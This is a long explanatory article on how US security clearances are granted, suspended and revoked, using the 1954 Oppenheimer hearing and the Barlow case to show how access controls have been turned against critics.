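# How security clearances and access controls have been used against critics, and what this means for AI labs

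## How access to secrets is granted and withdrawn

Personnel security is the set of rules an organization uses to decide whom to trust with secrets and when to withdraw that trust. In the US government it works mainly through the security clearance, an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. Clearances are meant to keep spies and leakers away from secrets such as weapon designs and the names of agents. But an official who can end someone's access can also shut that person out of a debate, and often end their career. Since at least the 1950s, government employees have accused their superiors of using clearances this way. AI companies now have vetting and access controls of their own, so the question of whether these are used against critics has come up for their staff too. The government system is older and much better documented, and most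 of the vocabulary comes from it.

### From application to access

An engineer whom a Navy office wants to hire for work on a classified sonar can't apply for a clearance on her own. The research organization RAND explains in its plain-language guide that she must be a US citizen and that a government agency must sponsor her for a post that requires classified access. The sponsoring agency starts the process and generally makes the final decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process*.

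She fills in an electronic questionnaire, gives her fingerprints and signs releases. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) describes the questionnaire as voluntary in *Investigations & Clearance Process*, but leaving out information can cost her the job, and falsifying it can lead to prosecution. Investigators then search police, court, school, employer and credit records, and may question her friends, neighbors and landlords. DCSA carries out 95% of federal background investigations, according to its *Personnel Vetting*, and has begun to automate some of the work. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human.

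The investigators only gather facts. Other people weigh them, in a step called adjudication. At many agencies, the sponsor's own security staff do this. DCSA's adjudicators do it for the Defense Department, and so for the Navy engineer.

A favorable decision doesn't by itself give her access to classified files. President Clinton set out the basic rules in Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information* (1995). Under the order, she must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that her work requires this particular information. Whoever already holds the information decides whether she needs it. So a colleague with the sonar test data has to check that she is eligible and that she needs the data, and should challenge her request if the reason for it seems weak.

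An agency can withdraw an employee's access by deciding that she no longer has a need to know. The 1995 order makes that decision discretionary and "conclusive", with no appeal. If a manager moves her off a sonar project, for example, she can lose access to its files without anyone having questioned her trustworthiness.

### Watching, suspending, revoking

The government used to reinvestigate people with secret clearances every ten years and people with top-secret clearances every five. Continuous vetting, in which automated checks of records send alerts to the employer, is replacing these periodic reviews. Vergun (2021), in *All DOD personnel now receive continuous security vetting*, reported that the program already covered about 3.6 million service members, civilians and contractors. It is harder to find out what happens to the alerts. Contractors have complained about the lack of figures,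 and Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported that DCSA was collecting more data. Adverse information can also come from a hotline, a police force or a co-worker, and the 1995 order encourages employees to report anything that raises doubts about a colleague.

If an alert or a tip arrives about the engineer, security officials may suspend her access while they look into it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described suspension as an interim measure in *Security Clearances* (1992). It protects the information until officials have resolved the doubt. Revocation ends her eligibility, and only revocation or the denial of a new clearance triggers the order's appeal rights.

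Those rights differ by employer. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2014) compared the procedures for the Defense Department's own staff with those for contractors. In the table, "hearings office" refers to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a body of administrative judges inside the department.

| Step | Navy civilian | Contractor's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer the proposal to revoke | 30 days | 20 days |
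| Who decides | An adjudicator | A judge at the hearings office |
| Time to give notice of appeal | 10 days | 15 days |
| Who decides the appeal | A Navy appeals board; a judge who hears her in person only makes a recommendation | The hearings office's appeal board |
| Right to cross-examine hostile witnesses | Not under the 1995 order | Yes, with exceptions |

If the engineer had done the same sonar work for a contractor, she would have had a hearing before a judge and a chance to question her accusers.

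### The guidelines and the whole person

Adjudicators work from a common list of concerns. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) contain the version that took effect in June 2017, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Directive 4 while acting as Security Executive Agent. They cover thirteen areas: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. For each area, the guidelines list conditions that may disqualify someone and conditions that may excuse the disqualifying ones.

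Under the whole-person concept, the adjudicator is supposed to weigh everything, good and bad, past and present, and reach "an overall common sense judgment". The factors include how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, what the motive was and how likely a repeat is. If the engineer ran up debts in a divorce and has been paying them off, the guidelines give the adjudicator good grounds to overlook them. If she deliberately left the debts off her questionnaire, she has a second and probably worse problem under personal conduct. A concern under one heading may be enough to decide the case against her, or several concerns, each too weak alone, may add up to a finding of poor judgment.

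Clearances are usually revoked for reasons unrelated to espionage. GAO's fiscal 2013 figures for Defense Department staff and contractors list criminal conduct as a reason 2,768 times, drugs 1,697 times and personal conduct 1,694 times, compared with 45 times for handling of protected information and four for allegiance. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) revoked 113 clearances that year, out of about 125,000 eligible employees, and cited personal conduct in 81 cases.

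### Why doubt counts against the employee

An adjudicator uses evidence about a person's past to forecast what they might do, whereas a criminal court decides whether they did something. That's why so many of the excuses in the guidelines depend on the conduct being unlikely to recur. Access must be "clearly consistent" with national security, and officials resolve any doubt in favor of national security and therefore against the employee. The reasoning is that a wrongly rejected engineer can work on something else, while nobody can take back a secret that has reached a foreign government.

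The case of Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who fled the Nazis to Britain in 1933, makes this look sensible. *What's the Context?* (2020), an article by British government historians, recounts that he received clearance for the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and moved to the Manhattan Project, its American counterpart, in 1943. He had volunteered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942. He gave his handlers detailed information about the bomb until 1949, according to the National Archives, which holds the files of MI5, the British security service. Signals traffic eventually exposed him, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in March 1950.

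According to MI5's files, investigators concluded that Fuchs matched a description from a secret American source, but their own inquiry found no evidence of espionage. His conviction rested only on his confession. If scientists had been allowed to keep their access until someone proved a case against them, Fuchs could have kept his as long as he didn't confess.

Officials had reason to doubt Fuchs years earlier but cleared him anyway. In *How atom spy slipped security net*, Reynolds (2003) found from the released files that MI5 failed to investigate Fuchs properly despite information from Germany that he had been a member of the Communist Party. In Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who recruited him, recalls some early difficulty over Fuchs's clearance. Peierls also recalls that most competent theorists were already busy with something important. The case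 supports the lopsided standard, but it supports competent investigation at least as much.

It also doesn't show how many harmless people would lose access over the same doubt. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 10,000 of those 3.6 million people is a spy, which makes 360 spies, and that some warning sign turns up in 90% of spies and 1% of everyone else. Removing everyone with the sign would remove 324 spies and about 36,000 people who weren't spies. A government might still accept that trade for nuclear weapons, but most of the people who lost access would be innocent of spying. Left-wing associations of the kind that should have stopped Fuchs also figured in the 1954 case against J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

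### Dissent, protected disclosure and leak

The engineer comes to believe that the sonar doesn't work as well as the Navy has told Congress. Her legal position depends heavily on what she does next.

An employee who disagrees with a design can argue with her superiors. Such dissent is an ordinary part of technical work, but the rules against retaliation may not cover her if she only has a different opinion of the design. Retaliation, which US directives also call reprisal, is harmful action against someone because of a report or criticism.

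She can report wrongdoing to someone with authority to hear it. Her report may be a protected disclosure, which the law shields because of its content and its recipient. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a guide on the inspectors general's shared website, sets out two tests under Presidential Policy Directive 19, the order that forbids agencies to retaliate through clearances. First, she must reasonably believe that wrongdoing has occurred, such as a violation of law, gross waste, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She doesn't have to be right. Second, she must report it to an authorized recipient. The obvious one is an inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside an agency with some independence from its management. For contractors' staff, the list also includes members of Congress, GAO, and company managers whose job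 is to deal with misconduct.

Or she can go to a reporter. If the material is classified, this is an unauthorized disclosure to the media, which the guidelines list as a disqualifying condition. Even if it is unclassified, the directive doesn't protect her clearance, although the guide notes that the general whistleblower statute can protect disclosures to the press against ordinary punishments such as demotion. CBS News reported in *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief* that in August 2026 the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary. The Pentagon alleged that he had given the media classified information about Air Force One, and an allegation is enough to revoke a clearance.

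These categories are hard to tell apart in practice. When an employee raises a concern with a manager, whether it counts as disagreement or a protected report depends on whether she describes a bad design or a false statement to Congress, and on whether the manager is authorized to receive such reports. Collecting proof is also risky, because opening files beyond her need to know or storing copies in an unauthorized place is itself a security concern, even if she intends to give everything to an inspector general.

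### What makes the system usable against critics

The guidelines do not make disagreement with a superior a security concern, but they are broad enough that a persistent critic will often have done something they cover, as will many people who have never criticized anybody. The personal conduct heading includes "any disruptive, violent, or other inappropriate behavior", unwillingness to comply with rules, and breach of a written commitment to an employer. The psychological heading covers behavior that seems paranoid or manipulative, even without a diagnosis. Volunteering for an organization that publishes on defense or foreign affairs can count under outside activities. This breadth makes a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one, easy to find and hard to disprove.

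The employee may also never see the evidence. The explanation she gets is only as detailed as national security permits, and under the 1995 order an agency head can certify that a particular step in the appeal would reveal classified information, which permanently removes that step. After GAO asked DHS to clarify whether employees could cross-examine witnesses, DHS wrote in 2015 that they could not. Some people get almost no explanation. Harry Hannah, who had worked in US intelligence for 41 years, was one of 37 people whose clearances the Director of National Intelligence revoked in a post on X in August 2025. By his own account in *Purged by Tweet* (Hannah 2026), he had no warning, interview or specific allegation, and learned of the revocation from a friend.

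Agencies can suspend a clearance before making any finding against the employee, and the suspension can last more than a year. GAO's *Administrative Due Process* (1993) found that the Defense and State departments had suspended clearances for long periods without telling employees why. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, later examined the cases of 106 FBI employees whose suspensions had lasted six months or more over the previous five years. In *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice’s Compliance with Whistleblower Protections* (2024), he reported that these suspensions lasted an average of 527 days before there was a decision or the employee left.

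Those employees were not paid while they waited. The FBI makes a top-secret clearance a condition of employment, so an employee whose clearance is suspended is also suspended without pay and barred from the building. Other agencies may find the person different work, and GAO found that the outcome depended partly on the manager's discretion. Horowitz warned that someone could have an employee's clearance suspended knowing that months without pay would push the employee to resign.

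Nobody can say how often this happens. Of the 24 DHS employees who appealed a revocation to the department's final appeals board in fiscal 2013, one got the clearance back, which could mean that the original decisions were sound or that the board was deferential. Courts seldom review the merits of such decisions. A DHS lawyer told GAO that many employees resign before a final decision, at which point DHS closes the case, so those employees, critics or not, don't appear in the revocation figures. Neither DHS nor the Defense Department could tell GAO how many people had received a proposal to revoke.

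## The 1954 hearing that ended Oppenheimer's access

Outsiders can read far more about the case against J. Robert Oppenheimer than about most clearance cases. The letter of charges, the opinions of the men who judged him and many of the FBI's memos are now public, and the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* contains the full testimony in 19 volumes. Readers can therefore compare the reasons officials gave in 1954 with what they were doing in private.

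After the war Oppenheimer became one of the government's main advisers on nuclear weapons. He chaired the scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons program, and then stayed on as a consultant. The Commission voted to end his access on June 29, 1954, one day before his contract was due to expire.

### The advice of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Within weeks the Commission asked its advisory committee whether the United States should put its resources into a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The committee advised against a "crash program" on technical, strategic, political and moral grounds, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history that quotes many of the case documents. Eight of the nine members attended the October meeting, and all eight agreed. Lewis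 Strauss, one of the commissioners, and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied against the advice. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue.

Oppenheimer's position on the hydrogen bomb changed with the circumstances. In a reply to a reader of his blog post *Oppenheimer*, the historian Wellerstein (2022) points out that Oppenheimer favored research on the bomb in 1945, opposed the crash program in 1949 and supported building the weapon by 1951. *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954), a Partisan Review essay that drew on the hearing transcript, found that people of very different politics, not only those on the left, had shared every one of his reasons.

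Oppenheimer kept giving advice that powerful people disliked. He annoyed the Air Force by contributing to a report that favored smaller tactical weapons for Europe over sole reliance on huge bombs, and by taking part in a study that urged more spending on air defense. He also argued in public for more candor about the arms race. Strauss had a personal grievance too, because at a 1949 congressional hearing Oppenheimer had mocked his worries about exporting radioactive isotopes.

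### From Borden's letter to the suspension

The FBI had kept a file on Oppenheimer since March 1941. The Commission cleared him in 1947 even though officials knew that his wife, brother and former fiancée had been Communists and that he had given money to the party.

After President Eisenhower signed Executive Order 10450 in April 1953, loyalty was no longer enough. A person's employment also had to be "clearly consistent" with national security, a phrase still used in today's standard. In June Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the Commission. Strauss told Eisenhower that he couldn't do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program. At about the same time Strauss advised a senator against letting Joseph McCarthy investigate Oppenheimer, partly because "some of the so-called evidence will not stand up".

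On November 7, William Borden, who had recently run the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that "more probably than not" Oppenheimer was a Soviet agent. Borden had collected nearly four hundred questions about Oppenheimer over the years, and had earlier commissioned a history of the hydrogen bomb program that named Oppenheimer as a primary cause of delay. The FBI thought Borden had distorted many of the facts, though it still called Oppenheimer a serious security threat. One of the Commission's security officials dismissed the letter as "a rehash of old stuff".

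The White House could hardly ignore the accusation against Oppenheimer, however weak, because McCarthy might find out and accuse the administration of sheltering a spy. On December 3 Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and classified information. Oppenheimer was in Europe, and Strauss and Hoover gave instructions not to tell him.

Oppenheimer learned of the charges against him on December 21, 1953, when Strauss and the Commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, showed him a list of them in Strauss's office. They gave him less than a day to decide what to do and wouldn't let him take the list away. They hoped he would resign. In his reply to Nichols the following March, *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (1954), Oppenheimer wrote that he had no wish to keep an advisory post if his advice wasn't needed, but that he could not accept the suggestion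 that he was unfit for public service.

That same month Strauss tried once more to avoid a hearing. He told Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, that if Oppenheimer offered to resign, he would try to have the charges withdrawn and the clearance temporarily restored. Oppenheimer's side proposed that the Commission restore the clearance and simply not consult him before it expired in June. Strauss and Nichols refused. Strauss seems to have wanted Oppenheimer to stop advising the government, since it's hard to believe he would have offered to restore access, even briefly, to a man he seriously expected to pass secrets to Moscow.

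### How an opinion became a security charge

*K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953), the letter of charges dated December 23, mostly concerns the years before 1944. Nichols listed Oppenheimer's Communist relatives and friends, his subscription to a Communist newspaper and his membership in Consumers Union, which a congressional committee had labeled a Communist front. Nichols wrote that "until disproved" these allegations raised questions about Oppenheimer's truthfulness, conduct and loyalty, so the burden of proof was on Oppenheimer from the start.

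The last charge concerned the hydrogen bomb. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had refused to cooperate fully after Truman's decision, had sent the advisory committee's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project, and had talked other scientists out of joining. But Nichols also listed Oppenheimer's opinions, charging that he had opposed the bomb "on moral grounds", claimed that it wasn't feasible, said that there weren't enough facilities and people to build it, and thought it politically undesirable. Nichols wrote that all this had "definitely slowed down its development". Eisenhower told a news conference the following April that there had been no delay.

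The Commission had asked for this advice, so officials needed a further reason to treat it as a security matter, and they pointed to Oppenheimer's alleged motives. Commissioner Eugene Zuckert later explained that the charge belonged in the letter because people had alleged that Oppenheimer was "improperly motivated". Nichols wrote in June 1954 that technical opinions have no security implications "unless they are reflections of sinister motives". On this reasoning, Oppenheimer's old Communist associations suggested a sinister motive, and bad advice given from that motive was sabotage.

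Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb was evidence of disloyalty only if a Soviet agent was more likely to give it than a loyal physicist. An agent in the chairman's seat might well have given that advice, but the whole committee agreed at that meeting, so it is very weak evidence about the chairman. Harold Green, the Commission lawyer who drafted the letter for Nichols, came to doubt the case. He asked to be taken off it in February 1954 and resigned from the Commission after the decision.

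### The hearing and its faults

Three men heard the case: Gordon Gray, a university president and former Army secretary; Thomas Morgan, a former president of the Sperry Corporation; and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. They sat from April 12 to May 6 and heard 40 witnesses, 32 of them for Oppenheimer, according to the witness guide to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

Linder (2020) remarks in *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)* that the hearing felt like a criminal trial, though it wasn't one. Oppenheimer could lose only his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) held in the majority opinion of its *Decision and Opinions* that he had "a just hearing": he had four lawyers, was present for all the witnesses and could cross-examine every one. Those are more formal protections than a Navy civilian can demand today.

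The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephones and bugged his lawyers' offices. When he left Strauss's office on December 21, he went to consult two lawyers in a room that the FBI had bugged at Strauss's request. The online history quotes McMillan's 2005 book, *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, which says the FBI's liaison officer carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or the Commission's trial counsel in the first half of 1954. Strauss later wrote to the officer that the surveillance had been most helpful because the Commission knew Oppenheimer's moves beforehand. The FBI evidently also had an informant at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Oppenheimer directed, according to the historian Gregg Herken's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* of his book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

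Strauss chose the three board members himself, largely because they seemed likely to rule against Oppenheimer, and he would later vote on the case himself. Before the hearing opened, the board spent a week reading the files with Roger Robb, the trial lawyer Strauss had brought in to present the Commission's case. The defense was not allowed to attend. While the board was deliberating, Strauss and Robb asked Hoover to meet its members and press them to find against Oppenheimer, but Hoover declined.

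Garrison had asked for documents in February, among them the minutes of the 1947 clearance, and Nichols refused every request. At the hearing, Robb questioned witnesses about documents that officials had declassified only shortly before, or on the spot. Garrison objected that if the Commission could declassify a paper in time for cross-examination, secrecy couldn't have been the reason for withholding it. The board read about 3,000 pages of file material in addition to the 3,000 pages of testimony, and Oppenheimer's lawyers never learned what much of the file material contained.

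Nichols answered part of this by pointing out that Garrison had turned down the chance to apply for a clearance on February 3, then changed his mind on March 26, too late for the background check. That mistake hurt the defense. But Robb got his clearance in eight days because Strauss hurried it along, and Garrison's request came 17 days before the hearing.

Robb cross-examined Oppenheimer as a prosecutor would a defendant, surprising him with documents about conversations more than ten years old. The Commission later quoted Oppenheimer's admission that he had once told a security officer "a whole fabrication and tissue of lies", but in the transcript Robb supplies those words in a question and Oppenheimer agrees to them. Oppenheimer's biographer Martin Sherwin told The New York Sun, in *Move To Restore Reputation Of ‘Father of A-Bomb’*, that Robb also met Teller the night before Teller testified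 and told him things that Robb knew would upset him. Atomic Archive's *The Oppenheimer Affair* quotes Teller's testimony that he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

Besides making the hearing unpleasant, these methods could damage Oppenheimer's credibility. Garrison complained that a witness surprised by an old document may seem evasive when he has only forgotten. By the end, the case against Oppenheimer rested largely on his truthfulness, and part of the evidence for judging it came from how he had answered Robb.

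### Loyal, discreet, not enthusiastic enough

The board reported on May 27. It found no evidence of disloyalty and much evidence of loyalty, and it credited Oppenheimer with an "unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets". It also rejected the most serious charges about the hydrogen bomb, finding that after Truman's decision he had neither openly opposed the project nor refused to cooperate. Gray and Morgan nevertheless voted against restoring his clearance, while Evans voted to restore it.

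A contemporary press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, gives the majority's reasons. They included a "susceptibility to influence", less than candid testimony, and conduct in the hydrogen bomb program that was "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about his future participation. They were disturbed mostly that he had not "enthusiastically supported" the program, and found that the work would have gone ahead with considerably more vigor if he had.

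Nichols needed a sinister motive to turn an opinion into a security concern. Gray and Morgan, the majority, found none but counted the episode against Oppenheimer anyway, because "whatever the motivation, the security interests of the United States were affected". By that test, any adviser who argues effectively against a weapon is a security risk if the government later decides it needs that weapon. The majority insisted that nobody should be tried for his opinions, but it also objected to Oppenheimer's politics and his success as an adviser. TIME's June 1954 report *THE ATOM* quotes the majority's concern that he had used "highly persuasive influence" on questions where his convictions weren't necessarily technical or in line with the country's "strongest offensive military interests".

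Gray and Morgan seem to have been uncomfortable with the result. They wrote, as TIME reported, that if they had been free to use "mature practical judgment", they could have recommended that the government simply stop consulting Oppenheimer. They thought the regulations forced them to answer yes or no on his clearance.

Evans thought Oppenheimer should be cleared. He considered some of Oppenheimer's judgment bad, but found nothing in the testimony to show that he had hindered the hydrogen bomb, and called the refusal to clear him "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". In his appeal, Garrison raised the ruling's consequences for other scientists. In a passage that TIME printed, he asked, "How can a scientist risk advising the Government" if a later board may weigh his enthusiasm for an official program?

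### From enthusiasm to character

Scientists protested against punishing a man for his opinions, and the officials who handled the case next moved away from that rationale. A section heading in Nichols's June 12 recommendation stated that the finding was not based on Oppenheimer's opinions. Nichols wrote that he had considered the hydrogen bomb evidence only for what it showed about Oppenheimer's truthfulness, and that he found it "disturbing" in that respect. The defense could not answer because Nichols sent his recommendation only to the commissioners. According to a concurring opinion in the Atomic Energy Commission's decision, the Commission had also refused to hear oral argument.

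On June 15 the Commission published the 992-page hearing transcript, although Gray had promised witnesses more than thirty times that the Commission would not take the initiative in releasing anything. Green later said the Commission released the transcript because an FBI bug had picked up Oppenheimer's lawyers saying that publication would devastate his image, and because Strauss wanted to bring three wavering commissioners into line.

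The Commission voted on June 29, with Strauss, Zuckert, Joseph Campbell and Thomas Murray against Oppenheimer and Henry Smyth for him. According to the majority opinion, he had lost the government's confidence through "fundamental defects in his 'character'" and through associations with Communists that went beyond "tolerable limits". The opinion also stated that neither the Commission nor the Gray board had attached importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate, though the board had listed his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program among its reasons.

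The majority gave six examples of bad character. Smyth (1954), a Princeton physicist who personally disliked Oppenheimer, answered them in his dissent.

| The majority's example | Smyth's answer |
|---|---|
| In 1943 he told Colonel Pash, a security officer, a false story about a Soviet approach | "Inexcusable", but 11 years old, regretted and never repeated |
| He backed the return of Rossi Lomanitz, a former student, to the project after learning that Lomanitz was a Communist and had been indiscreet | The letter was guarded, and he sent it to an officer who already knew both facts |
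| He told an officer in 1943 that he didn't know Rudy Lambert, a party official he had met several times | The charge depends on a garbled transcript |
| He wrote to a newspaper and contradicted his testimony to Congress about the physicist Bernard Peters | He was defending a scientist's right to a teaching job, and he sent Congress a copy |
| He left a colleague's doubts out of his 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb | He later handed over the colleague's letter in his own files, and the colleague raised no objection at the next meeting |
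| He told the FBI in 1950 that he hadn't known Joseph Weinberg was a Communist, though he had said so in 1943 | The charge depends on the same garbled transcript |

Smyth called everything except the false story to Pash "thin". But the fifth example brings the hydrogen bomb back into the case. Glenn Seaborg, the absent ninth member of the advisory committee, had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the bomb but couldn't conclude that the country should not make it. Oppenheimer didn't pass this on, and later testified that he hadn't known Seaborg's view. Even Smyth found it hard to see how he could have forgotten the letter. Robb's question about Oppenheimer's candor was fair, but he asked it only because of the policy Oppenheimer had recommended.

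The commissioners who voted against Oppenheimer disagreed on why. Zuckert (1954) disregarded the hydrogen bomb issue, saw no disloyalty and thought no single incident decisive, but considered the combination of incidents too risky. Murray (1954) wrote the strongest defense of dissent in the case. He argued that government can command a citizen's service but "cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm", and that a security system must never create a "crime of opinion". But he concluded that Oppenheimer was disloyal, because he took loyalty in a secret program to mean obedience to its security rules, and those rules restricted a man's friendships "however innocent in fact".

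Officials who keep changing their reasons but reach the same result invite suspicion of a pretext. That suspicion is well founded for Strauss, who had wanted Oppenheimer out before Borden wrote his letter. It fits Murray much less well, since he rejected the charge about opinions on principle and seems to have believed his own argument about obedience.

Zuckert also explained why the Commission hadn't let Oppenheimer's contract run out the next day. The Commission had made little use of him since 1952, but other agencies relied on the clearance it gave him. Los Alamos still sent him its reports, and the chairman of a White House science committee had recently written that his advice would be "of critical importance" to a coming study. If the contract had lapsed, the Commission would have stopped hearing his advice, but other agencies could still have asked for it. Zuckert meant this as a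 reason to settle whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. It also explains why revocation is so useful against a critic, since it keeps the critic from advising people who want to listen.

### Whether he could have passed an honest review

The Chevalier incident is a real problem for Oppenheimer's defenders. In late 1942 or early 1943, George Eltenton, acting for the Soviet consulate in San Francisco, asked Haakon Chevalier, a French professor and close friend of Oppenheimer's, to find out whether Oppenheimer would supply technical information. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited several months to tell anyone. When he told Pash in August 1943, he wouldn't name Chevalier, and he invented a story of three approaches instead of one. He gave the name that December, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, ordered him to. In 1946 he told the FBI that the earlier story was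 false.

While directing the most secret laboratory in the country, Oppenheimer had misled an investigation into Soviet espionage, and he admitted under oath that his silence had impeded it. The Commission also argued that he had committed a crime in 1943 if the story he told then was false, and was committing perjury now if it was true. Nichols believed the 1943 story was true. He argued that a man protecting an innocent friend wouldn't make up a story that made the friend look guiltier. But people who lie under pressure often lie badly, and Oppenheimer had held to the simpler version since 1946.

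Wellerstein calls the motive for the hearing "entirely a sham" but finds it very hard to say that Oppenheimer met the standards of 1954. He thinks the Atomic Energy Commission would probably have revoked the clearance even if it had followed its own rules. Besides Oppenheimer's lies, he points to the affair Oppenheimer had while running Los Alamos with Jean Tatlock, a former fiancée who had been close to the Communist Party. He adds that people would have legitimate cause for concern today if the director of a weapons laboratory had as many friends and relatives in a radical group.

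Others disagree. Sherwin said that Oppenheimer was "certainly innocent of the charge of being a security risk". Smithsonian magazine's *U.S. Reverses 1954 Removal of J. Robert Oppenheimer’s Security Clearance* quotes his co-author Kai Bird, who called the outcome "a travesty". However, The American Spectator's *The Undeserved Rehabilitation of J. Robert Oppenheimer* argues that the Commission was right to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance.

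Some of this disagreement is about what a clearance is for. Smyth thought that character and associations matter only as far as they affect the chance that someone will reveal secrets. On that view, the best evidence was that 11 years of nearly constant surveillance had not shown Oppenheimer revealing any. Smyth wrote that the system itself is "nothing to worship". Murray thought the system works only if everyone obeys it, above all the people at the top, so a breach disqualifies a person even if no secret escapes. A government that accepts Murray's view will find something against almost anyone it investigates for long enough. Smyth's view also carries a risk, because surveillance of a careful spy might turn up nothing for years.

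Even if Wellerstein is right about the standards, they could still have been a pretext for reopening Oppenheimer's file in 1953. The Commission's answer was that the hearing had uncovered facts "hitherto unknown" to it. That was true of some lesser matters, such as Seaborg's letter, but Oppenheimer himself had told the FBI about the gravest one in 1946, the year before the Commission cleared him. The majority also held it against him that he saw Chevalier again in Paris in December 1953, but by then Borden's letter was already circulating in the government.

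### What other scientists took from it

Scientists reacted quickly and publicly. According to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Eugene Rabinowitch, Leo Szilard and eight others signed an editorial for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1954. They affirmed their trust in Oppenheimer's integrity and separated the accusations about his old Communist contacts from those about the hydrogen bomb. After the board's ruling, The Press' *PROTEST BY U.S. SCIENTISTS* (1954) quoted a complaint that security policy was now "motivated more by the risks of politics than the risks of disclosure of information". In the June newsletter, the federation's Illinois chapter predicted that scientists willing to work for the government would soon be accused of having associated with Oppenheimer. *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)* (Aftergood, 2006) describes two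 statements in which the federation proposed better protection for employees' rights.

All this protest shows that the case didn't silence everyone. It is weaker evidence about a chilling effect, in which people who weren't punished stay silent because they fear they could be. Wellerstein gives one anecdote of this, about a friend who tried to organize a protest for Oppenheimer as an undergraduate at MIT and whose professors told him to keep his head down if he didn't want political trouble. There is no count of such silence among the advisers Garrison worried about, because an adviser who decides not to criticize a weapon leaves no criticism to count.

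Oppenheimer himself withdrew from public life. In 1963 the same Commission gave him its Enrico Fermi Award for his scientific and administrative leadership.

### What the 2022 order decided

On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department succeeded the Commission, vacated the 1954 decision. Her order mentions petitions from almost half the Senate and every living former or current director of Los Alamos, according to Will Thomas's comment on Wellerstein's post. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, Granholm (2022) blamed "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". In the order, she concluded that these failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". According to Smithsonian magazine's account of the order, she also found that the decision owed less to real security concerns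 than to the Commission's disagreement with Oppenheimer over nuclear policy.

She did not rule on the merits, so the order doesn't settle whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance. Wellerstein describes the result as "vacated but not vindicated" and thinks the department had good reason to stop there. Calling the concerns about Oppenheimer's character baseless would have implied that people may lie to security officers, and dismissing the concerns about his associations would have set a precedent for current cases. But Wellerstein also thinks that relying on procedure left open the possibility that the same result would have been acceptable if the Commission had followed its rules. He doubts that following them would have made the hearing fair, because Oppenheimer would still have had no presumption of innocence and, with his clearance suspended, couldn't have seen the classified evidence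 against him.

Senator Patrick Leahy said the order reaffirmed the freedom of government scientists to raise safety concerns or express unpopular opinions, and their right to a fair review if someone questions their clearance. But Granholm was correcting the record of Oppenheimer, who had been dead for 55 years, and Wellerstein saw no practical effect on anyone else.

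## How suspending access sidelines a critic

Eisenhower's order kept Oppenheimer away from classified information for almost seven months before the Commission ruled on his case. In later disputes, the suspension has often mattered more than the ruling. An employee complains or disagrees, and someone reports a concern about them to the security office, which suspends their access while it investigates. The employee can't do the job without access, so the agency sends them home or gives them menial work. The search for violations takes months or years.

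Each of these steps has an ordinary justification, so nobody has to plan the whole sequence. An exasperated manager can start it and a security officer who has never heard of the complaint can continue it, which makes retaliation easy to allege but hard to prove.

### How a complaint reaches the security office

Richard Barlow was an intelligence officer in the Pentagon's nonproliferation office. Judge Bruggink examined his case in *Barlow v. United States* in 2002 because the Senate wanted to know whether the government owed him anything. In July 1989, Barlow heard that a CIA witness had given Congress a misleading account of Pakistan's efforts to buy nuclear technology in the United States. The subject was sensitive because Pakistan could receive American aid only if the president certified every year that it had no nuclear device, and the administration was proposing to sell it F-16 fighters.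 Barlow took his suspicion to his supervisor, Gerald Brubaker, who let him check it with the CIA. When Barlow said he also intended to talk to two congressional staffers, Brubaker ordered him not to.

On August 3 Brubaker wrote a memo giving his reasons for dismissing Barlow, who was still on probation. Most of it concerned unfinished work and a "near obsession" with Pakistan, but it also mentioned the plan to see the staffers. Brubaker later testified that he hadn't considered Barlow a security risk and hadn't contacted the security division. The security office still used the memo as one of its two grounds for suspending Barlow's top-secret clearance on August 8.

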